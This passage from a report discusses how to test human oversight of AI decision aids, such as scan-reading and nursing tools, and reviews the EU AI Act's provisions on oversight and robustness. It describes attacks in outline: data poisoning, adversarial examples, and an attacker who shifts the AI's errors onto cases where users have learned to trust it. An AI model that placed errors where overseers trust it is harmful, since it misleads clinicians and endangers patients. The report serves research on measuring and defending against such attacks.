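Researchers usually have to hide the purpose of such a study. Clinicians who know that the AI will fail in the second block will look for the failure, and the measured w will be too high. But hiding the purpose means that clinicians take planted bad advice as genuine, so they have not fully consented to the experiment.

A reasonable compromise is for researchers to tell participants beforehand that the advice may contain errors and that some details will be withheld until the end. This warning may make participants slightly more careful, but it affects all the AI groups equally. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the deception, let people withdraw their data, and go over the correct diagnosis for every scan that came with wrong advice. Reviewing the diagnoses protects patients, because people who have worked with a biased AI can keep making its errors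 after they stop using it.

The scans should come from past patients whose treatment is over, so that planted errors cannot affect anyone's care. Employers should not see individual results, since a clinician who missed a planted cancer could otherwise suffer for taking part. An ethics committee would also want to know whether publishing the attack in full would help someone use it.

### A game without experts

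Cheaper methods can settle some of these choices before the main study. Bansal and colleagues built CAJA, an open-source platform, because tests in real workplaces offer little control over the AI and may mainly measure differences in expertise. In their object-sorting game, which runs on CAJA, players decide whether box-like objects are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers are random, so players can't get better at the task itself and can only learn to recognize when Marvin is wrong.

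In CAJA, the researcher can set the AI's accuracy, the payments, the number of features that players see, and how complicated or unpredictable the pattern of errors is. The researcher can change any of these at any point in the game to simulate a sudden fault, a gradual one or a repair. CAJA could also simulate an attacker who moves the errors to objects on which players have learned to trust the AI. A perfect player in the published experiment would have earned about $5 over 150 objects, so a study with hundreds of players is affordable.

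The features that give CAJA its experimental control also limit what it can measure. A player who distrusts Marvin can always request the correct answer, whereas a clinician who distrusts her AI may still get the diagnosis wrong. CAJA therefore measures whether people know when to check, but not whether their checks succeed. The game also has no equivalent of an explanation based on the content of a scan, and its instant feedback probably makes faults easier to detect.

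Bansal and colleagues also describe a test that needs no participants. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version of an AI got right that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old versions and 5,000 for the new ones. The new versions were better at telling the outcomes apart every time, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version is wrong on 60% of the cases where users had good reason to trust the old one. A hospital could calculate this score before each update and ask clinicians to test only the updates that score badly.

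### A simulation of nurses

Tajima's simulation of nurses is cheaper still. It calculates how often a nurse follows the AI from the AI's accuracy, her experience and the difficulty of the task, and runs 10,000 imaginary decisions for each of 27 combinations. In the fuller version, the team's error rate is

R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

where R is how often the nurse follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and p is the nurse's accuracy when she overrides it.

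Such a model is mainly useful for showing which unknown quantities matter most. For a novice on a complex task, lowering p from 100% to 60% raises the AI accuracy needed to keep errors under 10% only from 89% to 92%, because novices in the model rarely override the AI. Their ability to catch its errors matters much more. If they catch half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, the accuracy needed to keep errors under 20% falls from 78% to 52%. A study with real nurses should therefore concentrate on measuring how many of the AI's errors they catch.

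Other results follow from assumptions that nobody has tested on nurses. In the model, experienced nurses on simple tasks override even a perfect AI about 43% of the time. If they are right in 80% of those cases, 8.6% of decisions are wrong however good the AI becomes. Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to nine data points from three experiments with online workers, and estimated seven of them by eye from published graphs. A 10-point gain in accuracy raises reliance by about 2 points, but the interval is 0.2 to 2.3 points.

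The model also assumes that people have already adjusted to the AI's current accuracy, so it describes sudden faults poorly. For novices doing complex tasks with an AI that is right half the time, it predicts an error rate of 41%. If the AI's accuracy had just dropped from 90% and they still relied on it as before, the rate would be 47%. The model can't represent an attack because it accounts for how many outputs are wrong but not which ones.

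### What the law requires

The AI Act covers human oversight and robustness in separate articles, both of which apply to systems the law classes as high-risk. Article 14, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to detect and address anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

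The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the article as requiring the system itself to be resilient to errors and faults, and requiring measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions.

One phrase connects the two subjects. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons". But a provider could take this to mean that the software should tolerate users' mistakes, and not consider whether users can handle the software's errors. Neither article expressly requires a provider to measure how well people oversee a system while it is faulty or under attack. A company could test its model on adversarial examples and warn users about automation bias without ever testing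 whether users rely too much on the model when it is under attack.

Lawyers have criticised both provisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. Awareness is also a weak goal, since the one-time notice did little to help people in the experiment with compromised assistants. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the robustness rules and hope to inform the standards and measurement methods that will put those rules into practice.

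These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists employment, education and border control among the Annex III uses and places medical devices under the 2028 date. The Annex III deadline was originally August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which changed the law in July 2026, cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

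Even the 2028 date is uncertain for an AI that reads scans. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers rejected an exemption for medical devices when they agreed the 2026 changes. But a separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025, examined in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026), would move these devices to another part of the Act. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly.

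American rules require less before a device reaches the market. Hekler and Buettner report that the FDA clears about 97% of AI devices as substantially equivalent to existing ones. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance puts more emphasis on monitoring devices after approval, and in describing it, Hekler and Buettner don't mention any test of clinicians working with a failing device.

A European standard could still introduce a test of the model and its human oversight together. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act. They missed their August 2025 deadline, according to the European Commission. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) described the standards as still unpublished.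 Companies won't have to follow them, but authorities will presume that any company that does has met the law's requirements. If the standards cover the model and the oversight arrangements in separate tests, most companies will have little reason to pay for a study of both.
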